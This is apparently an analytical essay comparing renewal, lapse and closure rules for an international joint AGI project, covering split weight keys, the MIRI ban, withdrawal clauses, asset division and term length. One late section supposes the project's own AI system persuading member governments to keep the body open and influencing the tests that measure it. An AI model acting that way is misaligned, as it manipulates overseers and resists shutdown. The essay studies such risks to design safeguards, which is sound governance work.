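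MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would have about 78% and the other eight about 22% combined. The project could continue even if all eight destroyed theirs, so the formal votes would matter more.

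The second safeguard concerns the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

In a simple case of the method, the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Each person gets one value from a line that equals 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, whose values at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can draw the line and find 7, but one person cannot, because lines through a single point can have any value at zero. If six of nine people are needed, a curve that takes at least six points to determine replaces the line. In practice one would split the short key that unlocks the weights, because the weights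 themselves are enormous.

The weights would stay locked unless six founders acted, which puts a lapse rule into the software. Any four founders could keep them locked, even if the treaty's appendix gives them no such veto. The United States would hold one part out of nine. Unless it received extra parts, six other founders could unlock the weights without it, although the treaty would let it veto the decision to use them.

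| Action | Can the United States do it alone? | Can the United States alone block it? | Can any four other founders block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an ordinary decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take a major decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlock the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Shut down the data centres | Yes, as can any founder | No | No |

The first two rows assume that all equity carries votes and that the founder condition applies.

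How much the split weights protect the smaller founders depends on how often the project needs the key. If it unlocks the model once and leaves it running, four founders have influence only on that day. If the data centres need the key every month, the founders in effect renew the project's authority monthly. That would give them more influence than any deadline in 2045, but it would also let four governments interrupt the others' work at short notice.

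The safeguards also change who gains from a lapse. Without them, the American government could leave with the chips, the engineers and probably a copy of the model. With them, it would need five other founders to help unlock the weights. Otherwise it would have to train a new model, though the delay might be short. If four founders deleted their parts, only five would remain, and nobody could recover the weights even if a later vote restored the mandate.

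### How other proposals would end

Other proposals for international control of advanced AI differ widely on duration and exit:

| Proposal | Duration | How a state can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought: a joint project to build AGI | Interim, with new terms due by 2045 at the latest and no rule if they fail | No clause |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a ban on superintelligence | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters |
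| A 2026 proposal to limit the most advanced AI | Five years | Four months' notice |
| Multinational AGI Consortium: one body with a monopoly on advanced AI | No clause | No clause |

The fullest set of clauses comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban on developing AI that could destroy humanity until people can develop it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The agreement would not create a joint AGI body, but it raises the same question of who can end it.

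The proposed agreement would last indefinitely. A review conference would meet every three years but could not change the agreement by itself. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on any amendment. Either government could therefore keep the ban in force against the wishes of every other party. Scher and colleagues present this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them.

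Whether a reverse veto is justified depends on which mistake is worse. If the ban ended too early and someone built a system that nobody could control, no later vote would help. If it lasted too long, the world would lose years of medical and economic progress but could still correct the mistake. On those assumptions, a reverse veto is a sensible safeguard. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower will object that it lets two governments hold back a technology for everyone, perhaps long after the reason for the ban has gone.

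The agreement also has a lapse rule for emergency changes. The head of its technical body can change the limits on training or research immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States or China could therefore end an emergency restriction that the other wanted to keep.

A state could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three. It would also have to remove or disable every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even after it left, other states could sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

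Scher and colleagues worry that even this might not be enough, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as the United States and China installing kill switches in each other's clusters. Members could also move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Finally, all new chips could need continuing approval from several countries, so that they would stop working by default even though the treaty itself would continue by default.

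*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of duration, recommending that an agreement end after five years. In that time, the parties would set up an organisation to judge whether the conditions for relaxing the limits are met. Those conditions would cover preparedness for AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. A short term makes the agreement easier to sign, but the plan depends heavily on the new organisation being ready. A state that expects an unwelcome judgement might hold up appointments to it, as with the experts for the Iran panel.

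The paper recommends an exit clause largely because a country outside the agreement might develop advanced AI, and members would then need to respond. If there were no such country, the paper would omit the clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty bound its five members until the end of 1936, but from then on any one of them could end it for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, early enough to end the treaty on the first possible date. The precedent therefore supports a fixed term without exits better than it supports a lasting agreement.

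*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the oldest of these proposals and has the least detail on renewal or closure. It would give one international body a monopoly on advanced AI and ban everyone else from developing it. It sets no voting rule, duration or exit clause, and explicitly leaves political feasibility aside. It does set a default for the research itself, under which the consortium would stop building more capable systems unless it had proved the existing ones safe. Since nobody else could legally continue, a disagreement over the proof would halt advanced AI development in every member state, and the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether the proof was sufficient.

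## Default rules for a joint AGI body compared

Besides a plain continuation rule or a plain lapse rule, the founders of a joint AGI body could let some parts of the mandate continue and others lapse, or change the vote that keeps the body open. The seven rules below cover most of the possibilities. Each could apply to the nine founders in MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought. The table assumes that closure and renewal would both be major decisions, which the United States or any four founders could block.

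| Rule | What happens if members take no decision | Who can change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue until ended | The whole mandate continues | A major-decision vote can close the body |
| Renewal by major decision | The whole mandate ends on a set date | A major-decision vote can renew it |
| Renewal by majority | The whole mandate ends on a set date | Any five of the nine founders can renew it |
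| Split mandate | Bans and monitoring continue, but authority to train and deploy AI ends | A major-decision vote can renew the authority |
| Caretaker mandate | The body keeps a few duties, such as guarding the weights | A major-decision vote can restore the full mandate |
| Named group | The whole mandate continues | Any four founders can end it by giving notice |
| Negative consensus | The whole mandate renews itself for another term | Only all nine founders together can stop it |

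Renewal by majority can't mean a majority of the votes, because the United States holds 52% of them and could renew the mandate alone. The table therefore gives each founder one vote, much as each party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had one in 1995. A named group could be as small as one state, as in the Iran snapback. But Galbraith notes that a state may prefer a higher threshold because other states then share the political consequences of ending a measure, as they would in a group of four.

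A split mandate keeps the members' promises in force, including the promise not to train large models elsewhere, while a caretaker mandate keeps the organisation in existence with less to do. Founders could adopt both.

### Renewal unless everyone objects

Negative consensus is best known from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995. Before then, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel could hear a trade dispute only if every government agreed, and its report needed the same agreement to take effect. *Introduction*, an article on the WTO's later impasse, explains that a government could therefore block a ruling against itself.

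The WTO reversed the default for disputes. Under its rules, reproduced on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, a Dispute Settlement Body of all members sets up panels and adopts their reports unless every member agrees not to. That almost never happens, because the member that brought the case or won it would have to agree too.

Members kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointing judges to the Appellate Body. The United States has blocked appointments for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. According to Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, members failed for the 98th time in June 2026 to start filling the vacancies. At the same meeting China made its second request for a dispute panel, which members can stop only by negative consensus. But a government that loses before a panel can keep the panel's report from taking effect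 by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges.

A joint AGI body with the same rule could stall in the same way. The United States could not close it alone, but it could use its majority on ordinary decisions to cut the budget or leave senior posts empty.

### Three tests

The leading member might use the body to entrench itself, for instance by steering computing time to its own agencies. A member might threaten to let the mandate lapse unless it gets something in return, as Hungary and Slovakia did over the EU's sanctions. The body might also continue after its members agree that the work is done, because its managers and contractors find reasons to keep it going.

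| Rule | The leading member entrenches itself | One member threatens a lapse | Managers resist closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until ended | Poor: the United States can block closure and new terms | Good: nothing lapses | Fair: managers need the United States or four founders on their side |
| Renewal by major decision | Fair: four founders can end the mandate, but the United States may go on alone | Poor: the United States can credibly make the threat | Good: managers need the United States and five other founders |
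| Renewal by majority | Fair: five founders must refuse | Fair: nobody has a veto, but the United States can threaten to leave | Good: managers need five founders |
| Split mandate | Good if the bans hold, otherwise fair | Good if the bans hold, otherwise poor | Fair: development ends, but the monitors stay |
| Caretaker mandate | Fair: new training stops, but the United States may run the caretaker | Fair: a lapse costs the others less | Poor without a final end date |
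| Named group | Fair: four founders can act without waiting for a date | Fair: one member cannot make the threat, but four can at any time | Good: any four founders can close the body |
| Negative consensus | Poor: the United States can keep the body going alone | Good: one member cannot cause a lapse | Poor: managers need only one founder |

No rule does well on all three tests. Several of the ratings are close calls.

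### Stopping a leading member

Under renewal by major decision, four founders could refuse to renew a body that the United States had captured. The American government would keep half the data centres and probably the contractors, but it would lose other countries' money, an early place in the queue for advanced chips and the restraint that keeps its partners from training rival models. It could not easily get these alone, and the more it relies on its partners' restraint, the more a refusal would hurt it. The rule is rated fair rather than poor because the threat of refusal would work while the American lead was small, though it would probably fail once the lead was large.

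Renewal by majority is slightly worse on this test, although it removes the American veto. The United States would need only four other founders to renew the mandate, compared with five under the major-decision vote. A rule that prevents one member from blocking renewal also makes it easier for a leading member with loyal allies to renew the mandate.

With a named group, four founders could give notice as soon as they found evidence of capture, without waiting for the end of a term. But four of the smaller founders, with perhaps 7.5% of the equity, could close a body that all the others wanted. Requiring them to show misconduct first would reduce that risk but invite disputes over whether the conditions had been met, as happened after both notices on Iran.

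### Putting a price on renewal

The split mandate does best against a threat to let the mandate lapse, provided that the bans hold. Suppose the United States and its partners each rate the full joint project at 100. The American government rates developing AGI alone at 90 and a world in which nobody trains the largest models at 40. The partners rate a solo American project at only 20 and a halt for everyone at 60. (All the figures are invented.)

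| What a failed renewal leads to | American loss | Partners' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ends and the United States goes on alone | 10 | 80 |
| The bans continue and nobody trains the largest models | 60 | 40 |

If everything lapses without a deal, the American government can ask for large concessions in return for its vote, because it loses little. If the bans continue instead, it loses more than its partners do, so they can ask for concessions for their votes.

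This works only if the American government expects the bans to bind it. Suppose it and its partners both put the chance of that at q, and that it would go ahead alone if the bans did not bind it. Its expected loss is then 10 + 50q and the partners' is 80 − 40q. The two are equal when q is about 0.78, so with these figures the partners have the stronger bargaining position only if q is higher than that. Inspections and the partners' control over chipmaking equipment would affect both sides' estimate of q more than the wording of the clause would.

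A caretaker mandate also weakens the threat to block renewal, because the body keeps some of its functions if renewal fails. How much weaker the threat becomes depends on the caretaker's duties. If the caretaker can run existing models, sell access to them and train small improvements, hardly anyone has reason to fear a missed renewal, and the rule is close to continuation. If it can only guard the weights, members that need access to the models still have a lot to lose.

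### Closing a body whose managers object

Managers are more likely to report that closing isn't safe yet, or that a new risk needs one more project, than to refuse outright to close. They might be right. The people who run the systems would know most about the dangers of shutting them down, so members would find it hard to tell an honest warning from a self-serving one.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys earlier arms control and environmental agreements and finds none that sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a single state can leave.

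A set end date shifts the burden to managers, who then have to win votes to keep the body open. A caretaker mandate undoes much of this if it has no end date. Its staff would keep their jobs and custody of the model, and could stay on indefinitely by arguing that nowhere else was safe for the weights. The caretaker mandate therefore needs a final date and a named successor.

The split mandate leaves the monitors in place after development ends. That is rated only "fair" because somebody must eventually close the monitoring too. But unwanted inspectors do much less harm than an unwanted project to build superintelligence, so this may be the least worrying "fair" rating in the table.

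### Why a lapse favours the hosts

A lapse rule is less neutral than it may look, because it would not return members to their positions before the treaty. By the time the mandate ended, they would have paid for data centres, trained a model and probably given up their own projects. A lapse would leave each asset with whoever happened to hold it.

Under the draft, half the computing power would be in the United States and half in one or more of the other founding countries. If each host kept what stood on its territory, the result would differ a good deal from what members had paid:

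| | Share of equity | Share of computing power after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 50% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | 50% |
| Non-founding investors | 23% | None |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | None |

The smaller founders would gain the most, and the non-founding investors would lose everything they had paid for. The United States would still be in by far the strongest position. If the other eight founders had equal shares, each would hold about 6% of the computing power, an eighth of what the United States held. The United States would also have the engineers, unless the project had placed its contracts elsewhere.

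The ban on outside development matters more than the hardware. If it ended with the body, the country with the engineers would again gain most, because it could restart most quickly. China, whether or not it had joined, would also be free to buy and build whatever it could. A lapse clause that does not mention the ban therefore favours the strongest competitors.

### What winding up has to settle

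The 2006 agreement on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France (also on EUR-Lex), is a useful model because it sets out how the project will end. The agreement lasts 35 years, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down. At least eight years before it expires, the ITER Council must set up a committee to advise on an extension. At least six years before, the Council must decide unanimously whether to extend, and it can add no more than ten years in total. The organisation pays into a decommissioning fund while the reactor runs. At the end, the organisation hands the fund and the facilities to France, which may use them only for peaceful purposes.

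ITER has a lapse rule with a planned end. Giving the host everything makes sense for a fusion reactor, because what remains is largely a radioactive burden. A joint AGI body would leave behind data centres and a trained model, which would be valuable, so it would need the host to pay for what it kept. It could still adopt ITER's provisions for early decisions and lasting duties.

The model weights are the hardest asset to divide. ITER's members must license inventions made in the project to one another, royalty-free, for publicly funded fusion research. A similar rule for the weights would put copies of a dangerous system in many countries, and each would have to protect its copy from theft. Deleting the weights is safer, but the other members could not easily check that the host had kept no copy.

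Splitting the key among the founders, as the draft suggests, would help here, because any four could lock the model for good by deleting their parts. Deleting them would not affect copies made while the model was unlocked, so the body would need to record, from its first day, every machine that had held the unlocked weights.

Patents and software raise a simpler problem. The draft gives the body ownership of the project's intellectual property, and transferring it to a company is a major decision. After a lapse, nobody could make that decision, so the treaty should specify who would then own the property.

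Staff can leave, and they take their knowledge with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work on AI at the leading companies, and that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced systems. If a project closed suddenly, many of these people would need new jobs at once. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying a few hundred people well for several years would cost little compared with the data centres, though nobody could make them all accept.

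The draft lets the body change the limit on outside training, currently 10^27 operations, as methods improve. If the ban outlasted the body, the limit would stay fixed while its effect weakened. For example, if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years developers could do within the old limit what had once taken 8 × 10^27 operations. A split mandate therefore needs monitors with the power to lower the limit.

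Rules can outlast the institution that runs them if drafters plan for it. Scher and colleagues note that the WTO's founding agreement kept the GATT's rules but replaced its institutional structure. Members of an AGI body could likewise move the ban to a separate monitoring agency before development ended, so that closing the project would not affect the inspectors. The agency would need its own budget and appointments. If a single member could hold these up, the ban could remain in force on paper with no experts to monitor it, like the Iran sanctions.

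### When a key member leaves

Any of the seven rules could fail if an essential member left the body. Galbraith points out that a treaty's withdrawal clause usually lets a state end only its own membership. In practice, one departure can end the whole arrangement. Scher and colleagues note that after the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal because the other parties could still keep their promises.

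If New Zealand left the AGI body, little would change. If the Netherlands left, the project could continue for a while, but its next generation of chips would be at risk. If the United States left, the body would lose half its computing power, most of its money and probably its contractors. The American government would therefore hold something close to a renewal veto even if the treaty gave it none, so renewal by majority is rated only fair at resisting threats to let the mandate lapse.

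*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements, notes that forming an agreement takes every party's signature, but a withdrawal clause usually lets any one party leave. It argues that requiring everyone's consent to dissolve an agreement in effect assumes an outside enforcer, such as a supranational court or a contract backed by collateral. On that view, a continuation rule for the AGI body is only as strong as whatever stops the United States from leaving.

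Under the ITER agreement, no party may withdraw in the first ten years, and the host, the European Atomic Energy Community, may not withdraw at all. A party that leaves still owes its share of construction costs and, if it leaves while the reactor is running, its share of decommissioning costs. If an AGI body also barred hosts from withdrawing, the ban would cover the United States and any other founder with data centres. The American government would probably refuse to sign it, and a decommissioning bill would do little to deter a government that expected to be first to superintelligence.

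Collateral that the departing member needs would work better than money. Parts of the key and data centres on other founders' territory are collateral of this kind, but they would stop being effective once the United States had enough chips at home and its own copy of the model. A notice period also gives the others time to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a large data centre, because members may need to leave quickly. The danger for the body's partners is that a member leaves too quickly, so the twelve months that Scher and colleagues want would suit them better.

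### A body that can sway its own renewal

Organisations tend to lobby for their own survival, and a joint AGI body would have unusual means of doing so, because it would control a system that could write persuasive arguments, forecast the effects of closure and perhaps advise the governments about to vote. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states, and that an expiry date gives outsiders a fixed date to press for or against renewal. The body's managers could also lobby around that date.

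The choice of rule affects how many founders the managers have to win over. Suppose every founder would otherwise want the body closed, and the managers persuade each of the nine independently with the same probability. If the remaining countries supply any missing votes, the body's chance of surviving is:

| Rule | Each founder persuaded with probability 10% | Each founder persuaded with probability 50% |
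|---|---|---|
| Continue until ended | 10% | 82% |
| Renewal by major decision | 0.004% | 18% |
| Renewal by majority | 0.09% | 50% |
| Named group of four | 0.006% | 25% |
| Negative consensus | 61% | 99.8% |

Any rule that requires several founders' support to keep the body open would be adequate against ordinary lobbying, but if the AI system is very persuasive, only rules with a high threshold for renewal still give members a good chance of closing the body. The major-decision vote is the strongest defence, but it also lets the United States demand concessions in return for renewal. Founders should prefer it only if they fear the AI system more than they fear the American government.

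The independence assumption is doubtful. If nine governments took advice from the same model, its influence would probably reach all of them or none, and the choice of rule would then matter less than keeping the model out of the decision. The draft would have members limit the model's aims so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. This clause does not mention loyalty to the organisation itself, so a model that worked to keep the organisation open could satisfy it.

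Members could also have the renewal advice written by people who neither work for the body nor use its systems. ITER's own director-general chairs the committee that advises on whether to extend the project. That is a small risk for a fusion reactor whose council must agree unanimously and can add only ten years, but it would be reckless for an AGI body.

### How long a term should last

Under the rules with a set date, members also have to choose how much change to accept between votes. One rough measure of change is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In May and June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company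 Anthropic both put the more recent doubling time at about four months.

| Term | Growth at one doubling every four months | Growth at one doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 doublings, 8 times | 1.7 doublings, 3.3 times |
| Two years | 6 doublings, 64 times | 3.4 doublings, 11 times |
| Five years | 15 doublings, about 33,000 times | 8.6 doublings, about 380 times |

At the faster pace, a system that could handle 16-hour tasks at the start of a two-year term would handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, by the end. Members would be voting on a very different project from the one they had approved. The five-year figures are not forecasts, because the measure means little once a system can do nearly anything a person can.

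The measurements are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. It also warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Shorter terms require more renewal votes, and each vote is another chance for members to demand concessions or let the body lapse by accident. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, a body with one-year terms would have about a 39% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 66% for two-year terms and 90% for five-year terms, which need only one renewal. Two years seems a reasonable compromise for the authority to train and deploy new models, if the pace stays near four months. A slower pace would justify a longer term.

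The bans need different treatment, because a set end date would give rivals time to prepare, as Bunn warned about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could run indefinitely, with a review every two years. A majority could loosen them, but no single member could end them.

Members also need time between the vote and the end of the mandate. ITER's council must decide whether to extend its 35-year agreement six years before it ends. For a two-year mandate, the same proportion would be about four months. That is long enough for one more doubling but probably too short to secure the weights and find work for the staff. A caretaker mandate of six months to a year after a failed vote could provide the remaining time.

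Members might want to replace the fixed date with a trigger, such as a new vote whenever the time horizon had grown eightfold. A trigger would track progress more closely, but the body would own the most advanced systems and could influence the tests that measure it. A fixed date is cruder, but nobody can dispute when it has arrived.
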